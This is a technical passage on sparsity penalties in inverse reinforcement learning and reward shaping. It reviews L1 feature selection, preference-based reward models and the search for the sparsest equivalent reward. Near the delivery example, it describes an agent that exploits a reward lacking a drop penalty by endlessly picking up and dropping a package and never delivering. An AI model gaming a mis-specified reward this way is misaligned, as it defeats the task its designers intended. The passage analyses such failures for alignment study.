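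To see why, note that each feature now has two constraints, because its average may be neither more than λ too low nor more than λ too high. Give these constraints the multipliers u_j and v_j, neither of them negative. The Lagrangian is

H(P) + Σ u_j(E_P[Φ_j] − Φ̄_j + λ) + Σ v_j(Φ̄_j + λ − E_P[Φ_j]),

where H(P) is the entropy. Write θ_j for u_j − v_j. The terms that depend on P are then H(P) + θ·E_P[Φ]. The exponential distribution above maximizes them, and the maximum is log Z(θ). The tolerance contributes λ(u_j + v_j) for each feature. Lowering u_j and v_j by the same amount leaves θ_j alone and reduces this cost, so at the optimum one of them is zero and u_j + v_j = |θ_j|. The remaining problem is to minimize

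log Z(θ) − θ·Φ̄ + λ Σ|θ_j|.

The first two terms are the negative average log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Maximizing likelihood with an L1 penalty of λ is therefore equivalent to maximizing entropy with a tolerance of λ.

The slope of the log-likelihood in θ_j is the demonstrated average of feature j minus the predicted average. At the optimum, the predicted average is exactly λ too low for features with positive weights and exactly λ too high for those with negative weights. A feature whose predicted average is off by less than λ has zero weight. The problem is convex, so any weights that meet these conditions are optimal. We can therefore test whether a feature gets a nonzero weight by fitting the model without it. If the model's predicted average for that feature is within λ of the demonstrated average, the penalty leaves the feature out.

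### Preferences that the demonstrations barely test

Suppose a courier walks between two buildings every day. Each of the ten routes takes five minutes, and one crosses a flower bed. The courier dislikes long walks and would never step on flowers. The observer has a feature for minutes walked and a feature that is 1 if the route crosses the bed.

The courier walks 5 minutes on average, and so does someone who picks routes at random. Because the gap is zero, the penalty sets the weight on walking time to zero for any positive λ. Without the penalty, every value of this weight would fit the data equally well. The penalized estimate therefore implies that the courier doesn't mind long walks, even though the data provide no evidence for this. In a neighborhood with a five-minute route and a fifty-minute one, an agent with this reward has no reason to choose the shorter.

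The trips do contain evidence about the flower bed. A random walker crosses it on 10% of trips and the courier never does, so the gap is 0.1. If λ is 0.1 or more, the weight is zero. If λ is 0.05, the model must predict a crossing on 5% of trips, so e^θ/(9 + e^θ) = 0.05 and the weight is about −0.75. If λ is 0.01, the weight is about −2.4. The weight falls without limit, as it should for someone who would never cross, only as λ approaches zero.

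How small can the observer afford to make λ? For features that lie between 0 and 1, Dudík and colleagues set it to

λ = √(ln(2d/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of independent samples. (They use other letters.) With probability at least 1 − δ, every sample average is then within λ of its true value. With ten features and δ = 0.05, it takes about 300 trips to bring λ down to 0.1. If only one route in a hundred crossed the bed, the gap would be 0.01, and the observer would need about 30,000 trips before the feature could enter the reward. The strength of the courier's feelings makes no difference to these numbers, because a courier who never crosses has already produced the largest gap possible.

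The tolerance does have a real benefit. Dudík and colleagues proved that, with this λ, the fitted model's expected log loss exceeds that of the best model in the family by at most

‖θ*‖₁ · √(2 ln(2d/δ) / m),

where θ* is the best model's weight vector. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, so an observer can include thousands of candidates at little cost. In their bird data, a very weak penalty produced models with sharp peaks around single sightings of the Yellow-throated Vireo. With a penalty a hundred times stronger the peaks vanished, and the direction that a slope faces dropped out of the model altogether. But the theorem concerns predictions under the conditions that produced the sample. A model of the courier can predict every future trip between the same two buildings well and still have the wrong weight on walking time.

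An L1 penalty sets a feature's weight to zero when the demonstrations don't test whether the demonstrator cares about it. Treating the demonstrator as indifferent is a reasonable guess for most features on a long list, but a poor one for dangers that a competent demonstrator keeps well away from.

### Units and features that occur together

The penalty charges for the size of a weight, and the size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. Let φ₁ be distance in kilometers and φ₂ the same distance in half-kilometers, so that φ₂ = 2φ₁. The reward is

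θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ = (θ₁ + 2θ₂)φ₁,

and only the sum in brackets affects behavior. To charge 1 per kilometer, we can set θ₁ to −1, which has an L1 norm of 1, or set θ₂ to −0.5, which has a norm of 0.5. The penalty therefore puts all the weight on φ₂. The tolerance gives the same answer: an error of 0.1 kilometers in the predicted average is an error of 0.2 half-kilometers, so φ₂ reaches the limit while φ₁ still has slack.

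The choice is harmless here because either version describes the same preference, but it matters when two features agree only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Someone who walks everywhere at 5 kilometers an hour takes 12 minutes per kilometer on every route. If the observer records time in minutes, the L1 penalty selects time and drops distance. If the observer records time in hours, each kilometer takes 0.2 hours, and the penalty selects distance. If an agent later has to choose between a short route with a long wait at a crossing and a longer route with no wait, its choice will depend on which unit the observer used.

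Statisticians usually deal with this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Dudík and colleagues do the equivalent in their experiments by making each feature's tolerance proportional to its standard deviation in the sample. This removes the dependence on units but causes a problem when the demonstrator always avoids something. The courier's trips all have the value 0 for the flower bed, so the standard deviation and the tolerance are both 0, and the weight goes to minus infinity. That happens to be right for this courier, but a courier who doesn't care about flowers would also miss the bed on ten trips in a row about 35% of the time, and would then get the same weight. The theorem behind the scaling uses a somewhat larger value than the sample variance, which keeps every tolerance above zero.

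Scaling can't settle the choice between features that always occur together. Once scaled, time and distance are the same list of numbers, so the penalty is the same whichever one gets the weight. Suppose a lamp and a carpet are both at the east end of the corridor and nowhere else. A weight of 1 on the lamp, a weight of 1 on the carpet, and a weight of 0.5 on each all produce the same behavior and have an L1 norm of 1. Dudík and colleagues note that linearly dependent features can leave infinitely many optimal weight vectors, and that with two identical variables their method "may easily pick the wrong one". In practice, details of the solver determine which weights it returns.

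If the lamp moves to the west end and the carpet stays in the east, the lamp reward sends an agent west, the carpet reward sends it east, and the evenly split reward gives it no preference between the ends. Adding a squared penalty would at least select one reward, the even split, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1², but that reward is also wrong if the demonstrator only likes the lamp.

Whether two features can be distinguished depends on the alternatives the demonstrator had as well as the places they went. If the original corridor had a second lamp at the west end, without a carpet, someone who liked only lamps would have no reason to leave that end. A demonstrator who always went east would then be giving evidence that they liked the carpet, even though every visit to the east end included both the lamp and the carpet.

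### When L1 finds the right features in regression

Ordinary regression has a well-developed theory of when an L1 penalty selects the right features. There the data are outcomes, each a weighted sum of features plus noise, and the lasso minimizes squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of the weights. The true support is the set of features whose true weights are nonzero. The standard results say that the lasso recovers this set exactly, with high probability, under three conditions:

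- **The relevant features are distinguishable from one another.** No relevant feature is close to being a weighted sum of the other relevant ones.
- **Irrelevant features don't imitate the relevant ones.** If we regress any irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1, by some margin.
- **The relevant weights are large enough.** Each exceeds a threshold proportional to λ, and λ itself must be large enough to outweigh the noise, which means roughly √(log d / n) times the noise level for n observations.

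The imitation condition explains the earlier examples. Regressing minutes on kilometers gives a coefficient of 12, so the lasso can't be relied on to select distance when distance matters. It can select time when time matters, because regressing kilometers on minutes gives a coefficient of 1/12. For the lamp and the carpet, the coefficient is exactly 1, so the condition fails whichever feature is relevant.

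The condition also fails, less obviously, when a wrong feature equals the sum of the true ones. Suppose the courier dislikes noise and crowds equally, and the observer has a third feature, "market stalls", that equals noise plus crowds on every available route. The coefficients for predicting stalls from noise and crowds are 1 and 1, which add up to 2. A weight of −1 on stalls explains the behavior exactly as well as a weight of −1 on both noise and crowds, with half the L1 norm and half as many nonzero weights. The simplest reward by either measure is therefore wrong, and an agent that has learned it will avoid a quiet, empty market but not a noisy building site. Scaling the features to equal variance doesn't fix this, because the coefficients still add up to about 1.41 if noise and crowds are uncorrelated and equally variable.

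Demonstrations tend to violate all three conditions. An experimenter running a regression can often vary the features independently, but a demonstrator has to act in an environment where many features occur together, such as speed and the left lane of a highway. Good demonstrators also keep to a narrow range of behavior. In maximum-entropy IRL, the covariance of the feature totals under the model is the second derivative of log Z, so it determines how sharply the likelihood distinguishes one set of weights from another. For the flower bed it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of crossing. It equals 0.09 for a courier who walks at random and about 0.001 for one who crosses once in a thousand trips. The more consistently a demonstrator acts on a preference, the less the data reveal about its exact strength. And if a preference doesn't bear on any available choice, it has no effect on the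 data however large its weight is, so requiring a minimum size for the weights doesn't solve the problem.

Regression theory also assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the listed features plus random noise. In IRL, this means the true reward must be a weighted sum of the observer's features, and the demonstrator's mistakes must follow the assumed pattern.

### Experiments with demonstrations

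Most experiments on feature selection for IRL test whether the selected features let an agent reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. An early example is *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010). Its algorithm, FIRL, builds the reward from logical combinations of the relevant features in a list of simple ones, without using an L1 penalty. Levine and colleagues tested it in a simulated highway with many irrelevant features, using one "lawful" expert and one "outlaw", and evaluated the learned policies on a new stretch of road.

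| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's average features | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from the speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Maximum margin planning (MMP) fits weights to all the given features, and MMPBoost adds new features built from them. Neither discards irrelevant features, and under both the car soon slowed to the lowest speed. Levine and colleagues then gave MMPBoost only a speed feature they knew to be relevant. The resulting policy matched the expert's average speed to three decimal places, but it sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful expert avoided. The comparison supports selecting features when most are irrelevant, but all three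 measures describe behavior, so they don't show whether FIRL found the features that defined the experts' rewards. The same researchers' follow-up, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), presents a method that learns how relevant each feature is to the expert's policy while fitting a nonlinear reward.

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate candidate features automatically by taking every state variable and every product of two state variables, so four variables give 14 candidates. They estimate the probability of each demonstrated trajectory from how often the demonstrations visit similar states. Then they rank the candidates by F-statistic, which measures how well each feature alone predicts the log probability of a trajectory, and keep the highest-ranked ones. They learn the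 weights on these features with maximum-entropy IRL.

The F-statistic doesn't change with a feature's units, which is an advantage over a plain L1 penalty. But it scores candidates one at a time, so two near-duplicates get nearly the same rank. It can also give a feature a high score for the wrong reason, since a state may be common because the task's physics leads there and not because the demonstrator likes it.

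They tested the method on three standard control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a given height. The following table gives the average total true reward over ten test runs. Higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random selection | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
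| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected by F-statistic | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

Selecting features made a large difference in the pole task, where using all the candidate features failed. In the other two tasks, selection scored about the same as using all of them, though Baimukashev and colleagues also found that with selection the visited states were distributed more like the expert's.

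The experiment couldn't have shown that the method selects the true features, because the candidates didn't include them. The pendulum's true reward penalizes torque, which is an action, while every candidate depends only on the state. The pole's reward is 1 for each step it stays up, and the arm's is −1 for each step until it reaches the target height. Both rewards depend on crossing a threshold, so no weighted sum of squares and products can reproduce them exactly. The selected features were good substitutes for the true reward in the environments where the experts had trained. Baimukashev and colleagues compared policies because they did not think that comparing rewards directly was a meaningful way to measure success at the task.

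*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) is a robotics study that examines what happens when the environment changes. Its method infers the weights of a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed, by improving them step by step. It puts an L1 and a squared penalty on the change in the weights at each step, not on the weights themselves. This favors weights close to those at the start of the step. Every weight starts at 0.01, so a feature whose weight never changes keeps that small weight instead of dropping out.

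They tested these penalties on a simulated point that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Under the true weights, the new trajectories scored 1%, 19% and 13% worse than the demonstrated ones in three layouts. Removing parts of the algorithm in one layout showed that the penalties helped, but the L1 part was probably not responsible. Its coefficient was 10⁻⁶ and the squared part's was 10⁻², so the squared part was larger whenever a weight changed by more than 0.0002.

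The harder test used a simulated robot arm with 37 cost features. Here Mehrdad and colleagues left out the penalties and only kept every weight between 0 and 1. In the layout used for the demonstration, the learned weights gave a trajectory whose cost under the true weights was 14% higher than the expert's. After they moved the obstacles and the target, the learned trajectory had twice the cost of the one produced by the true weights. However, the learned weights kept the arm clear of the obstacles, while the true weights, which had been tuned for the first layout, sent the arm into them. So weights that nearly reproduce a demonstration can produce trajectories that diverge from those of the true weights once the layout changes. The study measured the difference in cost but didn't compare the learned weights with the true ones feature by feature.

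All these methods need someone to supply the features or a procedure for generating them. If the features are unknown, an observer can instead limit their number, which amounts to limiting the rank of the reward written as a matrix. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a limit to recover both the features and their time-varying weights.

### Sparse rewards learned from comparisons

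People can also reveal a reward by choosing between two options, and developers commonly use such choices to train the reward models that adjust language models. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyzes an L1 penalty in this setting. Each option is a list x of d features, and its reward is θ·x, where θ is the list of true weights, at most k of which are nonzero. A person prefers x₀ to x₁ with a probability that rises with θ·(x₀ − x₁).

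They give a reason to expect sparsity in what people want, which the early work on state rewards did not. A smartphone has thousands of attributes, but a given buyer may decide on price, camera and interface alone. If so, learning the reward takes far fewer comparisons. They measure the average squared error in the predicted reward difference between the two options in each pair. With d features and n comparisons, the best possible method's error shrinks like d/n without sparsity. If only k features matter, it shrinks like (k/n) log(d/k). When 100 of 2,048 features matter, the second expression is about seven times smaller, ignoring constants.

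Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for the L1 penalty, which is used in practice in place of an exact search. The first assumes almost nothing about the features and gives an error of order √(k log d / n). It holds even if two features are identical in every pair, because the error measures predicted differences, not weights. A reward that credits the carpet instead of the lamp can therefore have zero error by this measure.

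The second guarantee improves the rate to k log d / n and also bounds the distance between the estimated and true weights. It requires a restricted eigenvalue condition, meaning that no approximately sparse change to the weights leaves the predictions nearly unchanged. This holds if the average product of any two features, measured as differences between options, is at most 1/(32k), with each feature scaled so that its average square is close to 1. With five relevant features, the limit is about 0.006, so the features must be almost uncorrelated. Even then, the estimate may not select exactly the right features. If the estimated weights are within some distance of the true weights, every feature whose true weight is larger than that distance gets a nonzero weight, but irrelevant features may get small weights too.

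Comparisons have a clear advantage over demonstrations in meeting such a condition because the experimenter can choose the pairs, for instance a lit room without a carpet and a carpeted room without a lamp. Gleave and Toyer mention asking for comparisons as a way around the ambiguity of demonstrations, though this takes more mental work from the person.

Yao and colleagues first tested the penalty on artificial data with 100 features. They drew each feature independently, which makes the relevant ones about as easy to separate as possible. Over 20 repetitions, the L1 method had a lower error than plain maximum likelihood, especially when few features mattered or data were scarce. They knew which features truly mattered, but their main results report prediction error, not how often the method identified that set.

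They then trained reward models on two sets of human choices between texts. When they froze the language model Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the final layer of 2,048 weights, the penalty raised accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network and penalized just the last layer, the gain was 0.9% at the best penalty on a fitted curve. These gains show that the penalty helps predict choices, but the data include no true weights to compare with the learned ones.

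Even if a few motives explain people's choices, a reward built on the frozen model's features may need many nonzero weights. Those features are the outputs of a network, and a person's concern for, say, politeness may be spread over many of them. The L1 norm depends on the choice of axes. For example, the weight vector (1, 0) has a norm of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a norm of 1.41 and no zeros. On one of the datasets, the trained model kept about 4.5% of the weights after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200, or roughly 92 and 154 features. The other dataset showed almost the same increase. Some growth is unsurprising because the penalty was half as strong at the larger size. But if the method had already found a small fixed set of features behind people's choices, the count should have stayed about the same with more data.

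## Searching a shaping class for its sparsest reward

The L1 penalties described so far choose among rewards that can lead to different behavior, so a wrong choice can do harm. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the same preference more cautiously. They start from an existing reward, written or learned, and look for the simplest member of its shaping class. Since shaping preserves the ranking of policies, a perfect planner with the same discount factor behaves the same way under either reward.

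Jenner and Gleave wanted rewards that people can read. A developer who learns a reward from human feedback usually has no true reward to check it against. Training a policy and watching it is expensive, and if the policy performs badly, either the reward or the training could be at fault. The developer could inspect the reward itself, but shaping can make a simple reward look like a jumble of numbers. Jenner and Gleave therefore search the shaping class for its sparsest reward. They did not set out to find the reward the designer had in mind, and the sparsest one can be different.

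### The search over potentials

The method solves

minimize J(R'), where R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

over all potentials Φ. The original reward R stays fixed, and the method only needs to evaluate it, so R can be a neural network of any design. In a small grid, Φ is a table with one number per square. In larger environments it can be a small neural network. In either case gradient descent adjusts Φ to lower the cost J. In tasks that end, Φ must be 0 in the final states. Jenner and Gleave don't allow rescaling, which also prevents the search from lowering the cost by shrinking the whole reward toward zero.

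They try three kinds of cost:

- **L1.** The average of |R'| over transitions.
- **Logarithmic.** The average of log(1 + |R'|). This charges less for concentrated reward. Ten entries of 1 and a single entry of 10 have the same L1 norm, but their logarithmic costs add up to 6.9 and 2.4.
- **Smoothness.** The average absolute difference between the rewards on two consecutive steps, with or without the logarithm. A reader can then follow the trend instead of checking every transition.

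No single cost captures what makes a reward readable, so they suggest showing the user the best reward under each.

### Hand-shaped and learned rewards

The first tests used a 10×10 grid in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the Goal environment, the reward is 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. In the Path environment, the reward favors a diagonal path to the goal, so many entries are nonzero. Jenner and Gleave disguised each reward with three potentials: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), the negative of that distance, and random numbers. In every case, the search returned a reward close to the original. The Path result shows the benefit of searching only within a shaping class. A reward on a single square would be much sparser than the path reward, but potential shaping cannot produce it because it would favor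 different behavior.

They then trained reward models in the same grids, using two methods. Adversarial IRL alternates between improving a policy and adjusting the reward so that it separates the expert's behavior from the policy's. The other method fitted a reward to choices between pairs of trajectories, and the choices were generated from the true reward. The learned rewards stayed noisy after the search. The goal was somewhat easier to see in the preference-trained models than in the adversarial ones, which differed even more from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave infer that the models had not merely learned a shaped version of the true reward, and conclude that reward learning often produces rewards far from what the user intended.

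The first inference is sound, but the noise doesn't show how badly an agent would behave. The grid has 460 transitions (360 moves between neighboring squares and 100 that stay put), while a potential has only 100 adjustable numbers. If learning adds an independent error of the same typical size to every entry, the best potential can remove only about 22% of the squared error on average. The rest stays visible even when the errors are too small to change the optimal policy.

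The last environment was mountain car, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must rock back and forth to build up speed. It has infinitely many transitions, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during expert episodes. They again disguised the true reward with three potentials. For the two linear ones, the search with the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward up to a constant. For the third, more complex potential, the search simplified the reward but didn't fully recover it, and the L1 versions did worse than the logarithmic ones.

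Models trained on artificial preferences in mountain car also remained noisy, though the search made them much simpler. Jenner and Gleave attribute the remaining noise to real errors in the models, since the search had produced clean curves from hand-shaped rewards. But with the third potential, the search left complexity behind even though the model contained no errors, so their explanation calls for some caution.

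The improvement was largest when the artificial preferences came from a reward shaped with the optimal values, which imitates people who give credit for progress. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper, suggests that real preferences may have a similar effect. Suppose people prefer the trajectory with less regret, meaning the one closer to optimal behavior. A method that assumes they prefer the one with more reward then learns the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. In a deterministic environment, this function is the true reward shaped with the optimal values, so a search over potentials could undo the shaping. In a stochastic environment, it averages over the states an action may lead to, and a potential generally can't recover which of those outcomes the person valued.

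Later work also treats the search as a way to inspect learned rewards. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes it among the ways to evaluate a learned reward, on the grounds that what is true of the shaped reward may also be true of the original. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains a learned reward without changing it, because rewards built to be interpretable can perform worse. This concern is weaker when people only inspect the search's result and the agent trains on the original reward.

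In these experiments, the experimenters started with a simple true reward and made it complicated, so the results don't show how often a person's actual reward is the sparsest in its class. Two small cases show how it can happen that the actual reward is not the sparsest.

### A cost per step becomes a prize for arriving

Suppose a demonstrator wants to finish a task quickly. The reward is −1 for every step until the task ends, and γ is 0.9. Choose a potential of −10 in every state before the end and 0 at the end. An ordinary step now earns

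−1 + 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 0,

and the last step earns −1 + 0 + 10 = 9. The cost on every step has become a single prize for arriving.

The last step gains 10 because the final states of a task must have a potential of 0, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the potential were −10 at the end too, the last step would gain just 1, like every other step.

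The two rewards rank all trips the same way, because a trip's return is always 10 higher under the prize than under the step cost. A trip of n steps has a return of 10 × 0.9ⁿ under the prize and −10 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ under the step cost.

If only one move reaches the goal, the prize has one nonzero entry, the fewest possible in this class. The L1 norm can favor a different reward in the class. The following table compares three equivalent rewards for the corridor, where the task ends at state 5 and each move available in states 1 to 4 counts once, including the move into the wall.

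| Reward | Nonzero entries | L1 norm | Logarithmic cost | L1 norm with eight states before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | 8 | 8 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 9 for arriving | 1 | 9 | 2.3 | 9 |
| Penalties for moving left | 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 9.4 |

The third reward, also used in the first corridor example, takes the optimal values as its potential. It has the smallest L1 norm in the class when there are up to seven states before the end, and the reward for arriving has the smallest when there are eight or more. The demonstrator's motive is the same in every corridor, but minimizing L1 selects a reward that penalizes moving left in a short corridor and one that rewards reaching the east end in a long one. Only the smoothness cost selects the original reward here, because that reward is −1 on every step and never changes.

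The step cost and the prize rank routes differently when γ is 1, as it often is in tasks that end. An agent with the step cost still prefers a three-step route to a thirty-step one, while an agent with the prize gets 9 either way. When γ is between 0 and 1, the two rewards rank routes the same way, because both returns rise with the average of γⁿ.

The step cost and the prize can disagree once the agent is also rewarded for something else. Suppose the task can end in one step, or in three steps by a detour whose first step picks up a coin worth 3. At γ = 0.9, the detour is better by 1.29 under both rewards. At γ = 0.8, it is better by 1.56 under the step cost but worse by 0.24 under the prize, because delaying the prize of 9 by two steps now loses more than the coin adds. This is a small example of a result Skalse and Abate proved about changes in the discount factor.

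The set of possible endings matters too. An agent that loses 1 per step benefits from any ending, including a fall into a pit. If the pit is in the table, the shaped reward must also give 9 for falling in. If someone adds the pit later, with a reward of 0 for falling in, an agent with the prize walks past it to the goal, but an agent with the step penalty jumps in if the pit is nearer. The two rewards are then no longer equivalent, though the prize may well be closer to what the designer wanted.

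### Delivery becomes pickup

In the second case, a courier gets 1 for delivering a package, which ends the task, and nothing for anything else. The courier first picks up the package, and the only possible next move is to deliver it. Give the state "carrying" a potential of φ and every other state 0. Pickup then earns 0.9φ and delivery earns 1 − φ. For φ between 0 and 1, the L1 norm is

0.9φ + (1 − φ) = 1 − 0.1φ,

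which is smallest at φ = 1. The result is a reward of 0.9 for pickup and nothing for delivery. Counting nonzero entries gives a tie, but L1 breaks it in favor of the earlier event, because discounting makes an earlier reward smaller. If the courier has to carry the package for several steps with no other option, the reward at pickup shrinks by another factor of 0.9 for each step, and L1 favors pickup even more strongly.

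Now suppose the table also contains a "package dropped" transition, which the original reward sets to 0. It leads out of the carrying state, so shaping subtracts φ from it. The L1 norm becomes

0.9φ + (1 − φ) + φ = 1 + 0.9φ,

and the minimum is at φ = 0, which is the original reward for delivery. The pickup version would need 0.9 for pickup and −1 for dropping, a norm of 1.9. It would also have two nonzero entries instead of one. So an accident that the courier may never have had decides which event gets the reward.

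The result also depends on how much weight that accident gets. Jenner and Gleave weight all transitions equally in the grids, but in mountain car they average over a sample. Suppose the sample reflects how often things happen, and the courier drops a share p of all packages. The sparsity penalty per package is then 0.9 + p for the pickup version and 1 − p for the delivery version. The search therefore returns the pickup version whenever the courier drops fewer than one package in twenty, which is more likely if the courier is careful.

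As long as the pickup version includes the −1 for dropping, it is harmless to a perfect planner. Without that entry, an agent could pick up a package, drop it and pick it up again forever. If the dropped package is always within reach, this earns

0.9 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 4.74

from the first pickup on, compared with 0.9 for a pickup followed by a delivery. The agent would never deliver anything.

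### Why reward collects at bottlenecks

Both cases follow from how changing the potential at a single state changes the reward. Raising Φ(s) by φ adds γφ to the reward for every transition into s from another state and subtracts φ from the reward for every transition out of s. It also subtracts (1 − γ)φ from the reward for staying in s.

Suppose a state has k transitions in and m transitions out, with a reward of r on every transition out and 0 on every transition in. A potential of r at that state moves the reward to the transitions in and changes the L1 norm from mr to γkr, which is lower whenever γk is less than m. If the reward starts on the transitions in, the same comparison determines whether moving it to the transitions out lowers the norm. Sparsity therefore favors bottlenecks, where a few transitions can carry reward that would otherwise be spread over many. In close cases, the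 discount factor makes L1 favor the earlier transitions.

The nonzero count can be misleading here too. Suppose a museum visitor wants to see any one of four exhibits, each behind its own door off a lobby. The original reward has four entries of 1. If the lobby has a single entrance and leads only to the exhibits, the sparsest equivalent reward has one entry, 0.9 for entering the lobby, which describes someone who wants to reach the lobby rather than see an exhibit. If the lobby also had a door back to the street, that version would need an entry of −1 for leaving through it, but it would still have only two nonzero entries, compared with four in the original.

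If the courier that cannot drop the package can stand still while carrying it, waiting earns −0.1φ, which also counts toward the L1 norm. The norm is then exactly 1 for every φ between 0 and 1, so the reward for delivery, the reward for pickup and every mixture of the two tie.

A squared penalty avoids ties between rewards in the same shaping class. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) treats shaping as the gradient of a potential, by analogy with a force field in physics. It defines the divergence of a reward at a state as the weighted sum of the rewards on outgoing transitions minus γ times the weighted sum of those on incoming transitions. It proves that every shaping class has exactly one member whose divergence is zero everywhere, and that this member has the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the weighted sum of squared rewards).

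For the courier who can't drop the package or wait, that member gives about 0.50 for pickup and 0.45 for delivery. When the table includes dropping, it gives 0.32 for pickup, 0.64 for delivery and −0.36 for dropping. A unique answer is useful for measuring the distance between two rewards, which is one of the purposes Jenner and colleagues had in mind. But this answer spreads the reward over several events, and it still depends on which transitions the table contains and how much weight each one gets. Jenner and colleagues insist on stating the weights explicitly because no choice of weights is neutral in continuous environments.

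### Learners and readers

The choice of reward within the class can affect an agent that has to learn by trial and error, though not a perfect planner with a complete table and an unchanged discount factor. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same corrections as a learner with the original reward whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s).

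For the step penalty, this means that an agent that gets 9 for arriving and starts with estimates of 0 learns the same way as one that gets −1 per step and starts with estimates of −10, the value of never finishing. Neither agent's estimates change before it first arrives, so each wanders until it reaches the end by accident. An agent that gets −1 per step but starts with estimates of 0 finds each action worse than expected, which drives it toward actions it hasn't tried.

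Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalizing every action, or changing the initial value estimates, is enough to make goal-directed exploration tractable. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, summarize an earlier analysis by the same pair, in which the estimates start at zero. If only the goal carries a reward, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states, but with a penalty per step it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

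Sowerby and colleagues confirmed the ordering on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. They also report that the best action beats the next best by about 0.0485 under a step penalty of 1 and by 0.0024 under a goal reward of 1. This second difference comes from scale, since shaping leaves such gaps unchanged and a step penalty of 1 is equivalent to a goal reward of about 20 at this discount factor. Exploration would still be slow with the larger goal reward, because the agent receives only zeros until it first reaches the goal.

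A sparse reward isn't always slower to learn from, since a dense one can also start a learner off badly. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the shaping potential in a 25×25 grid, which in theory gives the best possible guidance. When all the initial estimates were 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of 0 or 0.01 it converged quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle from 0. The effects are harder to predict for neural networks, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence carries over to nonlinear models. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge the general problem that an agent trained on the original reward may end up with a different policy from one trained on the simplified reward that people inspected.

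People can misread a reward even when the algebra is exact. Someone who checks the courier's reward and sees 0.9 for pickup may conclude that the model failed to learn about deliveries. Someone who sees 9 for arriving may think the agent values the destination, when it is indifferent to where it stops. People read a reward partly to predict behavior in situations the table leaves out, and equivalent rewards suggest different predictions there. Showing the best reward under several cost functions helps, since a reader who sees both "−1 for every step" and "9 for arriving" is less likely to take either literally.

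Jenner and Gleave also consider other equivalence classes. If the dynamics will never change, one could move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the action's average reward stays the same. This would allow simpler rewards and might remove some of the noise in learned models. But the simplified reward could favor different behavior if the dynamics did change, and a reader would have no warning.

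### Sparse rewards by design

A designer who already knows the intended reward can use sparsity without inferring anything from it. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) studies a teacher who knows the original reward and its optimal policies, and wants to give a learner a replacement that is easy to read and easy to learn from. These aims conflict. Shaping with the optimal values gives the best action in every state the highest immediate reward, which makes learning trivial, but it also gives almost every state a nonzero reward.

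Their method allows nonzero rewards only in the goal states and in at most B others. Within that limit, it maximizes a measure of how clearly the best actions stand out to a learner who looks 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps ahead. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original one. Trying every set of B states would take too long, so the method adds one state at a time, always the one that helps most.

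The first test was a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 at the goal. Devidze and colleagues picked five important states by hand, such as the entrances to rooms, and gave +1 for the best action in each and −1 for the others. Q-learning with this reward settled on suboptimal behavior. This did not happen when their method set the rewards for the same five states. The method worked about as well when it also selected the states, using three instead of five.

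The second test resembles the courier's task. An agent on a line earns a reward only if it picks up a key and then reaches the goal. The agent failed to learn under this original reward, but learned well under a designed reward that was nonzero in five of 40 simplified states besides the goal. The designed reward included a large reward for picking up the key. The key and the package are both bottlenecks, so rewards are placed on both, but here the constraint ensures that an optimal agent still goes on to the goal.

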